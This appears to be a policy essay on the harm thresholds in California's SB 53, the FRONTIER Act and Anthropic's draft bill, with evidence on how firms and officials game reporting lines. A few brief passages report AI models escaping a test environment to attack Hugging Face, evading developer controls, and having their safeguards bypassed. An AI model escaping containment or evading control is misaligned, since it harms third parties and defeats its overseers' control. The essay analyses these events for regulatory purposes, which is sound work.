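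The Hugging Face intrusion would have been a difficult case. OpenAI disclosed its part two days before Obernolte introduced the bill. The attack was over by then, so it would have been hard to call harm above the line imminent. But a company was still using models that had escaped a test environment and attacked a real target, and a Secretary could plausibly have found that this posed a present risk.

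The older mining law has a better definition. It treats a danger as imminent if a condition could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before somebody can fix it, so the relevant period is the time a repair would take. Under the same test for AI, a danger would be imminent if a catastrophe might well happen before the developer could repair its filters or an evaluator could finish checking them. If the repair took a day, there would be little need for a 45-day order. If the developer had already published the model's weights, it could never fix the problem, so any serious danger would qualify.

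An order would not help much in that last case. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it doesn't bind a thief or a stranger who has already downloaded the weights, so section 8 is useful for open-weight models only before release.

The licensed organizations that verify the largest developers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this duty covers only about five companies, although the power to stop a model covers every frontier developer. Section 8 also doesn't require the Secretary to act on a referral, even a credible one.

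Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not limit action on other grounds. If a model endangered 30 people, the Secretary could not use section 8, but another agency could still use any other law available to it. The government would therefore have to follow stricter procedures for a danger to 60 people than for a danger to 30. The severity line protects developers as well as the public, because a developer whose model crosses it gets a hearing, a deadline and access to a court.

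### The Anthropic draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the line in California's act.

Anthropic's draft has a shorter list of causes than the FRONTIER bill, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the draft, which mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's controls. If that description is complete, the draft would not cover a model that helped somebody make nerve gas, however many people it endangered, unless the model had also evaded control.

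The main difference is that a federal court would decide. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court and make its own case against the model, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic draft |
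|---|---|---|
| Severity line | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The same |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| When a judge gets involved | After a final order | Before any order |
| Role of the judge | To check that the Secretary was reasonable | To decide everything afresh |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by Commerce | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |

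Suppose Commerce's experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and the company's experts say 1 in 100,000, each with a respectable argument. Under the FRONTIER bill, the judge could uphold the order because the government's estimate was reasonable and well explained. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to decide which experts were right. If the judge couldn't tell, Commerce would probably lose, because the party asking a court for an order normally has to prove its case. With estimates this far apart, how much the judge defers to the government could easily matter more than whether the severity line is 50 people or 500.

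The draft would also require the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't instruct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Judges weigh the hardship on both sides when they consider an ordinary injunction, and it is hard to see a good reason for listing only one side here. The test may be less lopsided than it sounds, though, since the court would already have found an imminent risk of mass harm before weighing the harm of an order.

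Calvin, who called the draft infuriating, argued that it would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. This seems right, because the draft would keep state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would bar every other agency and official from doing so. Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticized the evaluators' role, predicting that without licensing they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe enough, so only Congress could tighten the rules as the technology changed.

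Hashim does say the draft improves on the FRONTIER bill in some ways, such as its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented a policy framework the company had promoted since June, and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Cimino suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. As reported, the promised revision covers the preemption clause but not the rule that a court decides without deference.

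A better argument for involving a court than the spokesperson's is that an administration might be tempted to use the power to switch off a company's main product against a company it dislikes, and a judge with a lifetime appointment is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary. Federal judges can also act quickly, sometimes within a day, on a request for a temporary restraining order. This argument supports prompt review by a judge, but it doesn't require the judge to ignore the agency's expertise. Congress could get much of the same protection by letting a court review a provisional order in its first week.

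### The June 2026 restriction

Anthropic had a recent reason to worry about an administration's use of this kind of power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes this as the first time the US had applied export controls directly to model weights. (A January 2025 rule would have done so, but Commerce dropped it before companies had to comply.)

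The Commerce Department can send a company an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, and Commerce doesn't have to hold a hearing or publish its reasons first. Nor does it have to show that harm could reach 51 people, $1 billion or any other amount, because export-control law has no numeric severity threshold. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the ordinary court review that a final order under section 8 would get.

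An export licence requirement aimed at foreigners can also disrupt a service for Americans, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, and an online company often doesn't know its users' nationality. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) calls the episode a recall and treats it as part of a federal approach with no clear strategy.

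Anthropic had little warning. Days earlier, on June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI that relied on voluntary oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order did not require formal licensing or preclearance. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that, under stated policy, the company should have felt free to release Fable without the government's approval, but that common sense suggested otherwise. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Department of War, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

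That dispute makes the restriction hard for outsiders to judge. Safeguards that users can bypass are a real danger in a powerful model, and the government may have acted for the reason it gave. But when officials don't have to state a level of harm, a probability or their evidence, nobody can easily check whether safety was the real motive. A severity line would not have settled that question, but it would have required Commerce to make a specific claim, such as that the flaw could lead to a cyberattack costing over $1 billion.

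The FRONTIER bill might not prevent a repeat. Its exclusivity clause covers any federal action that limits a model's deployment if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. If Commerce justified an export restriction by saying a foreign army might use the model, the company would have to persuade a court that imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

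### What mistakes cost

A government that wrongly pays an insurer can usually ask for the money back. Mistakes about stopping a model are harder to undo. If the government fails to stop a model that then helps kill thousands of people, no later order can reverse those deaths. If it stops a harmless model, it can lift the order, but section 8 provides no compensation for the lost time. Users would also suffer losses, and a hospital or power company that depended on the model might have to replace it overnight.

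The mistakes can be compared roughly in money. Suppose a widely used model is worth $100 million a day to its users and its developer, over and above the next best model. Suspending it completely for 45 days costs $4.5 billion. A narrow restriction, such as blocking some biological questions, might cost 1% of that, or $45 million. If the order would certainly prevent the catastrophe, it is worth its cost when

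P × H > C

where P is the chance of the catastrophe during those 45 days, H is the harm and C is the cost of the order. The table gives the smallest P that justifies each kind of order, at $10 million per life.

| Catastrophe | Harm | Full suspension | Narrow restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths | $510 million | Never justified | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 deaths | $10 billion | 1 in 2.2 | 1 in 220 |
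| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 220,000 |

By this calculation, even a catastrophe that was sure to happen would not justify suspending the whole model if its severity were right at the line. Many people would find that monstrous, and they could fairly object that a company shouldn't be allowed to let 51 people die for the convenience of others. But the table shows that 50 people is a low line for a full shutdown and a fairly sensible one for a narrow restriction. The power to restrict only part of a model's use may therefore be the best part of section 8, because a partial restriction can be justified at much lower probabilities of catastrophe.

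Delaying a model's release usually does much less harm than withdrawing it later, because nobody depends on it yet. The case for delay is stronger if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the government can lift a delay after 45 days but the developer can never take the weights back. Section 8 applies the same test before such a release as after an ordinary launch, but a rule could reasonably accept weaker evidence before the release.

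Some drawbacks of stopping a model don't fit into the table. A model that can attack computer networks can also help defenders find their own weak points, so withdrawing it may leave them worse off while attackers use something else. Officials might also use the power too freely. thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, quotes a critic who warns that requiring approval before release would slow deployment, raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators' hands. That criticism is strongest against a system in which every model needs permission. Section 8 lets a developer release its model unless the Secretary steps in, so most companies would never have to wait.

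It will be hard to tell from experience whether the Secretary is making good decisions. Suppose the Secretary rightly suspends models whenever the chance of a million deaths over the next 45 days is 1 in 1,000. In 999 of 1,000 such cases, those deaths would not have happened even without the suspension. Even a perfectly run system would look like a long series of false alarms, and the developers would have every reason to say so. With a compensation threshold, by contrast, somebody eventually adds up the losses and finds out whether the decision was right.

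### Where the federal bills stand

As of early December 2026, none of these federal proposals is law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan).

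Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a rival bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The FRONTIER Act makes Commerce the only department that can restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly refers to section 8, so Lieu's bill would need that reference if Congress passed both.

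The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again in the new Congress.

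## What is counted: people, dollars, one incident and its cause

A severity threshold only works if people know which harms to add together. After a disaster, a court can decide this from contracts, flight times and repair bills, but that can take years, as it did in the insurance dispute over the World Trade Center.

### One occurrence or two

In July 2001, companies controlled by the developer Larry Silverstein leased the World Trade Center. They arranged property insurance of about $3.55 billion per "occurrence" from about two dozen insurers. On September 11, hijacked planes hit the two towers about 16 minutes apart. The insurers owed up to $3.55 billion if that was one occurrence and up to $7.1 billion if it was two.

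Most of the World Trade Center's insurers hadn't issued final policies before the September 11 attacks, so the courts had to work out which draft wording each had agreed to. The insurance broker's form treated losses from "one series of similar causes" as one occurrence. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the attacks were plainly a single occurrence under that definition. A form from the insurer Travelers didn't define "occurrence", and the court left its meaning to a jury.

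In 2004, one jury found that most of the insurers in its trial had agreed to the broker's form. Another jury found that the attacks were two occurrences for nine insurers, which doubled the most those insurers could owe from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. Silverstein's side could then collect up to about $4.6 billion. The last settlements, in 2007, brought the total close to that.

Nobody disagreed about what had happened that morning. Whether the same attack counted once or twice depended on a definition or, where there was none, on a jury's decision.

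California's AI act doesn't define "single incident" either. Silverstein wanted two occurrences because the insurance limit applied to each one. An AI developer would also want a disaster split into as many incidents as possible, but so that none of them crosses the threshold.

### Ten thousand thefts

Suppose criminals release AI agents that, without supervision, break into the payment systems of 10,000 small firms and steal $200,000 from each. Theft by an unsupervised model is one of the scenarios in the act. The $2 billion total is twice the act's $1 billion severity threshold, but each theft alone is only 1/5,000 of it.

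Earlier drafts had broader rules for adding up harm. SB 1047 combined the damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure over "multiple related incidents", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). In July 2025, SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025). One gang's campaign of thefts would easily have fit that wording. By September the legislature had shortened it to "single incident".

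Courts often treat a deletion like that as deliberate, so a developer would have a good argument that 10,000 thefts are 10,000 incidents. The state could reply that a single attack can have many victims, as a computer worm does. That reply would be fairly convincing if the agents emptied all the accounts in one night through the same software flaw, but much weaker if 300 unconnected thieves used the model over a year.

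For a forecaster, the odd thing is that the harm most likely to be left out is also the easiest to predict. If the agents make 20,000 independent attempts and half succeed on average, there is about a 95% chance that the total will be between $1.97 billion and $2.03 billion. The chance that any one theft exceeds $1 billion is zero. P(X ≥ s) is therefore almost 1 or exactly 0, depending on the aggregation rule. (Real thefts through a shared flaw wouldn't be independent, because one repair could stop them all. But a shared flaw also makes them look more like one incident.)

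A legislature could avoid having to decide where one incident ends by using a yearly total, as the terrorism insurance program does for its $200 million threshold. But a model with a billion users might contribute to $1 billion of ordinary fraud a year, much as the telephone network does, and a law meant for catastrophes would then apply to petty crime. The July 2025 wording looks like the best of the three, since it would add up one gang's thefts but not those of unconnected people who used the same model.

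### A slow epidemic

An epidemic is easier to count as a single incident, although it may last for years. Suppose a group uses a model's expert advice to make a virus and infects ten people with it. Each infected person infects 1.3 others on average, about ten days later, and 5% of all those infected die or become seriously ill.

After 30 days, about 62 people have caught the virus and three of them are dead or seriously ill. The number who are dead or seriously ill passes 50 after about 130 days. The best reading is that they all count, because the act covers harm "arising from" an incident in which a model helps to create or release a weapon. The release is the incident, and the later deaths arise from it.

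Some after-the-event rules stop counting too early to work in a duty to prevent disasters. The nuclear rules count people who die or go to hospital within 30 days, and China's accident tiers generally use the same period for deaths. Investigators need a cutoff so that they can eventually finish, but forecasters don't. The AI acts have no cutoff, which suits an advance duty, since a 30-day limit would exclude pathogens that spread slowly enough to go unnoticed.

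The developer still has to guess how people will respond. The outbreak may end with three victims if health officials trace the first cases within a month, but it could reach thousands if they don't. This uncertainty probably matters more than any doubt about what "incident" means.

### What caused it

Most schemes that apply after an event use a simple causal test. The terrorism program covers losses "resulting from" an attack, and plant operators report a chemical release "resulting in" death or damage. Causation can be disputed in borderline cases, but investigators are tracing events that have already happened.

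The test in California's AI act is whether a developer's conduct will "materially contribute" to the harm. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had used "causing or enabling", which was potentially very broad because even an internet connection enables a cyberattack.

"Materially contribute" resembles a test from British injury law. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had developed a lung disease from dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from that source had contributed more than negligibly to the disease, even though nobody could show that the man would otherwise have stayed healthy. California juries in ordinary negligence cases ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", and it usually isn't if the same harm would have happened anyway. It isn't clear which approach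 a court would take to the AI act.

The difference greatly affects a forecast. Suppose ten groups try to carry out a mass poisoning each year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A developer then releases a model. Eight of the groups use it, and the chance of success for each of them rises by half, to 1.5 in 1,000.

| | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Part of that chance from groups using the model |
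|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1.0% | None |
| With the model | 1.4% | 1.2 percentage points |
| With the model, if it also helps defenders cut every group's chance by a third | 0.93% | 0.8 percentage points |

Counting every attack in which somebody used the model gives 1.2 percentage points, but the model adds only 0.4, because two-thirds of those attacks would have succeeded without it. Detectives who found the model's advice on a poisoner's laptop could easily make the same mistake, even with a real attack to study. A forecaster who wants to know what releasing the model would change has to estimate what would happen with and without it, and compare the two.

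In the last row, the model helps some attackers but makes the public slightly safer overall. The acts leave unclear whether a developer may subtract the attacks that its model prevents, though the words "materially contribute" suggest that it may not. That reading may be right for a duty to plan, since a developer should still try to keep poisoners away from a model that does more good than harm, but it would be a poor reason to withdraw the model.

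The comparison also depends on what else would be available if the model didn't exist. Suppose five companies release equally capable models. Each can truthfully say that removing its own model would change nothing, because the poisoners would switch to another. Under a strict comparison, none of the five contributed to the risk, although together they raised it by 0.4 percentage points. A contribution test like the one in *Bonnington* handles this better, as does the clause in the state acts that bars a developer from citing another foundation model as the public source of dangerous information.

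The FRONTIER Act bill has that clause too, but it may have reopened the gap elsewhere. The House text covers help with weapons only if the assistance "is not publicly available", while California requires "expert-level" assistance. A developer could argue that help is publicly available if a rival's public chatbot provides it. The same phrase also covers help with cyber weapons, whether or not a person supervises the model, so in that respect the bill is broader than the state acts.

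### Deaths, injuries and property

The AI acts count deaths and serious injuries equally and require a combined total of more than 50. Thirty deaths and 25 serious injuries meet the threshold, as do 51 serious injuries and no deaths. Many older laws set separate thresholds for deaths and injuries. China's highest tier begins at 30 deaths or 100 serious injuries, and the old Czech rules set the threshold for people in hospital at ten times the threshold for deaths.

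Counting serious injuries together with deaths brings in many more events. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, including one who died many years later, and severely injured about 50 others. It falls far below a line of 50 deaths but would probably cross the line in the AI acts. People often overlook that injuries count. Even the committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 summarizes the line as "more than 50 deaths".

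Counting deaths and serious injuries together also makes forecasting easier. How many victims of a gas attack die depends on how quickly ambulances arrive and whether hospitals have the antidote, but a victim who survives with serious injuries still counts toward the total. The acts don't define a serious injury, though. The chemical regulation uses admission to hospital, which is easy to check.

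The thresholds for people and dollars are joined by "or", so harm counted under one does not count toward the other. An attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million in property meets neither threshold, while one that breaks the legs of 51 people and damages no property meets the first. A combined score would avoid this result, but legislators would have to decide how many dollars of damage equal one death.

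Johnstone (2026), in *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model*, argues that the pairing reveals the price AI companies put on a life. Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of people gives $20 million each. But the companies didn't choose the figures in California's act, and low damage doesn't offset the deaths, because meeting either threshold is enough. TheSUM would also be rather high as a price, since American agencies typically use somewhat over $10 million per life when they weigh the benefits of a safety rule. The pairing does suggest that legislators thought the two kinds of disaster were serious enough for the same treatment.

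California's wording raises another doubt. The definition lists people, then property damage, then the words "arising from a single incident". There is no comma before "arising" (the FRONTIER bill adds one), so a lawyer could argue that only the property damage has to come from one incident, and that deaths from many incidents can be added up. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, splits the definition into (a) people and (b) property without settling the point. The argument will probably fail, because the list of scenarios is attached to the same phrase. If the phrase applied only to property, the act would cover deaths from almost any cause.

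The bill, like the state acts, excludes lost share value from property damage. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million worth of a company's data and its shares lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts. This is sensible because the share price partly reflects the cost of the same damage, so counting both would count some of it twice. Share prices are also nearly impossible to forecast, since they depend on investors' fears at the time.

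It is harder to say whether lost business counts. If an attack shuts down a country's card payments for three days, shops may lose $3 billion in sales although nothing is broken or stolen. Commercial insurance often covers lost income after an insured event, so it can count towards the terrorism program's thresholds. The final text of SB 53 refers to "damage to, or loss of, property", which does not obviously include lost sales. The July 2025 draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have been wider. Developers who read the final text narrowly could leave out much of the cost of a major outage.

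### Where the figures came from

| Bill | People | Money | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Related incidents, for attacks on critical infrastructure |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident" |

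SB 1047 also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, so a court could have counted a disaster that met none of the specific tests. SB 53 has no such clause.

Legislators don't appear to have publicly explained why they chose thresholds of $500 million, 100 people or 50 people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the sponsors had narrowed SB 53 since the summer to answer its opponents, such as dropping audits and lowering the maximum penalty. The list doesn't include the change from 100 people to 50, perhaps because it widened the bill. That change may have been a trade for the narrower aggregation rule, but that is a guess.

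Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, describes the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. That is plausible and nothing to be ashamed of, since no calculation would have produced 50 rather than 40 or 70.

Later proposals copied the figure. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended that a federal law define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. The FRONTIER bill uses the same threshold, as does Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained and reported on in October. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the company took the threshold directly from California law.

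Copying a definition avoids argument and helps companies subject to several laws. But California chose the figure for an act about plans and disclosure, while the two federal texts also use it to decide when the government can stop a model. Nobody publicly justified the figure for California's act, and using it to stop a model has heavier consequences, so that use needs a justification. Cimino seemed to accept some of this, and wrote that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

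### Does the line permit 50 deaths?

The October draft made the figure widely known, mostly as a scandal. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) has the bluntest headline. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the draft would let technology firms dictate how many deaths are acceptable. Civic Shout's petition *Tell Congress* objects that nobody would let drug companies decide how many people must be harmed before a regulator can act.

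The phrase "free kills" is wrong because the threshold concerns predicted harm, a point conceded in the petition. No one has to die first, and officials don't have to expect 50 deaths. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 51 people, the expected number of deaths is about 0.05, but the risk may still be material.

The broader reply is that a threshold only marks where one law applies. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, points out that setting a threshold for the power to block a release doesn't mean smaller harms are acceptable. China's rules send an accident that kills 29 people to the provincial government instead of the State Council, but that doesn't make the accident acceptable. Cimino defended the draft similarly, arguing that the threshold leaves companies' liability and the government's other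 tools in place.

How well that reply works depends on what the authorities can do when a harm falls below the threshold. It works well for California's act, because negligence law and other existing laws still apply to a model that endangers 30 people.

This argument works less well for the October draft, which would also stop states and other federal agencies from using some of their own powers to suspend a model. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. If blocking orders are the only practical way to suspend a model quickly, and none is available for a danger to 30 people, then the threshold does in effect keep the model running. Victims' families could sue, but only after the harm was done.

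The petition's comparison with medicines is fair. American law lets the health secretary suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard to the public, without requiring a minimum number of victims. A legislature could give officials a similar power over AI models and reserve the numeric threshold for deciding which developers' plans need the closest review. Officials would then have more discretion, which Anthropic's draft was designed to limit.

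### Inflation

When a governor asks for federal disaster aid, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) divides the estimated cost of the public damage by the state's population and compares the result with a dollar amount called the per capita indicator. The indicator was $1 in 1986, and FEMA has adjusted it every year for inflation since 1999. For disasters declared in the year beginning October 2024, it was $1.89, or about $75 million for California. It would have been about $2.90 if FEMA had also accounted for inflation between 1986 and 1999. The indicator guides FEMA's advice to the President, who can still approve aid when the damage falls below it.

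The terrorism program's $5 million line, by contrast, hasn't moved since 2002, so attacks qualify that would once have been too small.

The $1 billion threshold in the AI acts is also fixed. At 3% annual inflation, prices would rise by a factor of 1.03^20, or about 1.81, over 20 years. A $1 billion loss in 2046 would then equal about $554 million in today's dollars, and the threshold would have to rise to $1.81 billion to keep its value.

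Drafters have accounted for inflation only in coverage thresholds. Anthropic's June proposal adjusts its $500 million revenue figure for inflation but leaves the severity threshold as it stands in SB 53. The FRONTIER bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the figures for computing power, revenue and spending, partly to account for inflation, and requires a review at least every two years. It does not let the Under Secretary raise the severity thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

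Failing to adjust a dollar threshold for inflation would matter for a trigger applied after the event, because a few more bills would exceed the threshold every year. It would matter much less for a forecast. With the power law used earlier and a tail exponent of 1, 20 years of inflation would raise the chance of exceeding the threshold by about 81%, whereas two competent evaluators can differ by a factor of ten or more over the same model on the same day. Inflation would also make an advance duty more cautious, because developers would have to plan for somewhat smaller disasters.

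Inflation slowly changes the balance between the two thresholds, which stay fixed at 50 people and $1 billion. At $10 million per life, $1 billion is now worth 100 lives. If the value of a life rises with prices, $1 billion will be worth about 55 lives in 20 years, and the two thresholds will, by coincidence, roughly match.

A fixed dollar threshold would do more harm where crossing it takes away a right. Illinois's Senate Bill 3444 would have protected qualifying developers from liability for harm of at least $1 billion, and inflation would have extended that protection to smaller disasters every year.

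## How firms and officials behave near a line

A definition specifies which harms count, but someone still has to estimate the total, and that person often has a stake in the result. Suppose a chemical leak injures nobody and causes about $1 million in damage. The operator must report it to the Chemical Safety Board if the estimate is $1,010,000 but not if it is $990,000. Much of the estimate depends on judgement, such as whether a scorched pump needs replacing or only cleaning. By lowering the estimate 2%, the operator can avoid a report and perhaps an investigation, whereas the same percentage cut to a $3 million estimate would leave it still required to report.

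Bunching is economists' term for an unusual pile-up of cases just on the favourable side of a line. To measure it, they usually fit a smooth curve to cases too far from the line to have been manipulated, then extend the curve across the line. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a paper on money laundering, explains this method. If the curve predicts 100 cases just below the line and 95 just above, but the records contain 150 and 45, about 50 cases have probably moved from above the line to below it.

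A cluster of cases just below a threshold doesn't show how they got there. Operators may have lied about the damage, or they may have limited it by rushing to contain the leak. The difference matters a great deal because safety laws are meant to encourage quick containment.

### China's death ceilings

In 2004, after years of deadly accidents in mines, chemical plants and other workplaces, China gave local officials safety targets called "death ceilings", according to the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). Each province received ceilings for several categories of accidental death, and exceeding one would hurt its officials' chances of promotion.

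In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared provinces' reported deaths with their ceilings. In each category, they found far fewer totals just above the ceiling than just below it, and they took this sharp break as a sign of manipulation.

Better safety alone would be unlikely to produce such a break. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 1,000 deaths and improves safety until the expected total is exactly 1,000. If the deaths are independent, chance shifts the total by about 32 in either direction in a typical year. The province then has about a 12% chance of recording 1,001 to 1,010 deaths, and about the same chance of recording 991 to 1,000. Further improvements would lower the whole range of outcomes without cutting it off at 1,000.

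But officials can watch the count during the year. If it reaches 980 by the end of November, they could close the most dangerous mines until January, which would produce a break and save lives, at least for a month. Changing the records is easier. China's accident rules generally count a road death only if the victim dies within seven days, so somebody could keep a death out of the count by dating it to the eighth day.

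Some evidence also suggests real gains in safety. Fisman and Wang found that reported deaths fell more in provinces that gave lower-level officials safety incentives, but those officials also had more reason to hide deaths.

A companion study by Fisman and Wang found that Chinese companies with political connections had higher worker death rates than other companies, but that the gap was smaller in provinces where officials' promotion depended on meeting safety targets. This is some evidence that the targets changed more than the paperwork, although connected companies may have been better at hiding deaths. The targets probably saved some lives and corrupted some of the records, but the break at the ceiling can't show how much of each.

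Fisman and Wang also checked whether provinces reported extra deaths to get an easier target the next year, since each year's deaths influenced the next year's ceiling. They found no evidence that any did.

### Railways, data breaches and securities

American railways must report train accidents that cause more than a set amount of damage. In 1989 GAO, the congressional auditor, checked the records of five railways. The railways should have reported 52 of the 532 accidents they had left unreported, or about 10%, and 61 of the 521 unreported injuries. GAO also found railways understating the cost of damage, which can keep an accident below the reporting threshold.

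These figures are old, and GAO didn't test for bunching. A review of unreported accidents can only find missing reports, so the counts alone can't distinguish evasion from carelessness.

Pipelines would allow a better test, although there doesn't seem to be a published one. If operators had been understating damage to stay below the reporting threshold, their estimates should have stopped clustering just below $50,000 and started clustering just below $122,000 when the gas threshold rose in 2021. The test is probably hard to do because it would need records of accidents that nobody had to report.

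Health-data breaches in the United States have the same problem. A public government website lists breaches that affect at least 500 people but not smaller ones, so outsiders can't see whether breaches cluster at 499. They can see many breaches of exactly 500, but that number is high enough to trigger publication. Bluesight's *A note about 500 breach markers* (2024) points out that organizations often enter 500 as a placeholder before they know the real number. Change Healthcare did this in July 2024 for a breach that turned out to affect about 190 million people. A researcher who mistook the placeholders for manipulation would conclude that organizations were avoiding publication when their reports had triggered it.

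Some of the discretion comes before anyone counts. *To report or not report health care data breaches* found a grey area in which hospital privacy officers decide for themselves whether to report, and their education and experience affect the decision. An incident that an officer never classifies as a breach won't be counted above or below the threshold.

The clearest null result comes from securities law. Parts of a 2002 law passed after accounting scandals apply only to companies whose public float (the market value of shares that insiders don't hold) is at least $75 million. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found no detectable bunching, or unusual clustering of companies, just below $75 million from 1993 to 2002. It found modest bunching from 2003 to 2015, mostly before 2010. Firms seem to do little to stay below a threshold until crossing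 it becomes expensive.

### When the figure is a forecast

With enough effort, an auditor can recount the dead or get a second quote for repairing a locomotive. An auditor can't check a forecast of harm against a true value, because years without a disaster usually don't disprove even a badly wrong estimate of a rare event. Somebody who wants a smaller figure can therefore choose a milder scenario or a more optimistic model without falsifying any record.

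Forecasts bunch near legal thresholds. Public bodies in Colombia estimate a contract's value before they buy, and larger contracts require more demanding procedures. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) compared those estimates with the thresholds that applied to each body each year.

| | Small-purchase threshold | Tender threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Excess purchases just below | 49,631 | 3,157 |
| Share of purchases in that range | 86% | 63% |
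| Excess without estimates exactly at the threshold | 37,070 | 2,706 |
| Purchases missing just above | 3,536 | 301 |

The law allows an estimate exactly at the threshold, but most of the excess remains when those estimates are excluded. For small purchases, the excess is 14 times the number of estimates missing just above the threshold, so officials can't have created most of it by lowering estimates that were slightly too high. They may have split big purchases into several small ones, or lacked a firm estimate and entered the highest figure that qualified for the easier procedure. Unlike a company predicting a catastrophe, a public body can make the outcome match its estimate by buying less.

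The $100 million line for US regulations is closer to an AI forecast, because agencies predict a rule's effects on the whole economy. *OIRA Avoidance* (2011), a *Harvard Law Review* note, examined rules from 2000 to 2010 that ended up above the line and checked whether the agency had initially classified them that way.

| Agency | Rules | Moved above the line during review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
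| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 78 | 16 | 21% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Department of the Interior | 22 | 4 | 18% |

The Interior Department's four rules dealt with contentious subjects such as oil royalties and abandoned mines. The White House reviewers never reclassified the department's routine rules on hunting migratory birds.

The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a bunching test. Some of the rules had started with an "undetermined" effect, estimates change as officials redraft a rule, and five EPA rules moved the other way. The comparison also misses any rule that an agency kept below the line.

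Two former heads of the reviewing office disagreed about how much agencies deliberately kept rules below the $100 million line. Donald Arbuckle recalled agencies splitting rules and choosing low estimates, and said EPA was especially good at it. Sally Katzen blamed mistakes more than strategy. She recalled that few outstanding rules were near $100 million when the office checked them in 1993. Her recollection is the best evidence against widespread bunching, because the line had existed for 12 years by then.

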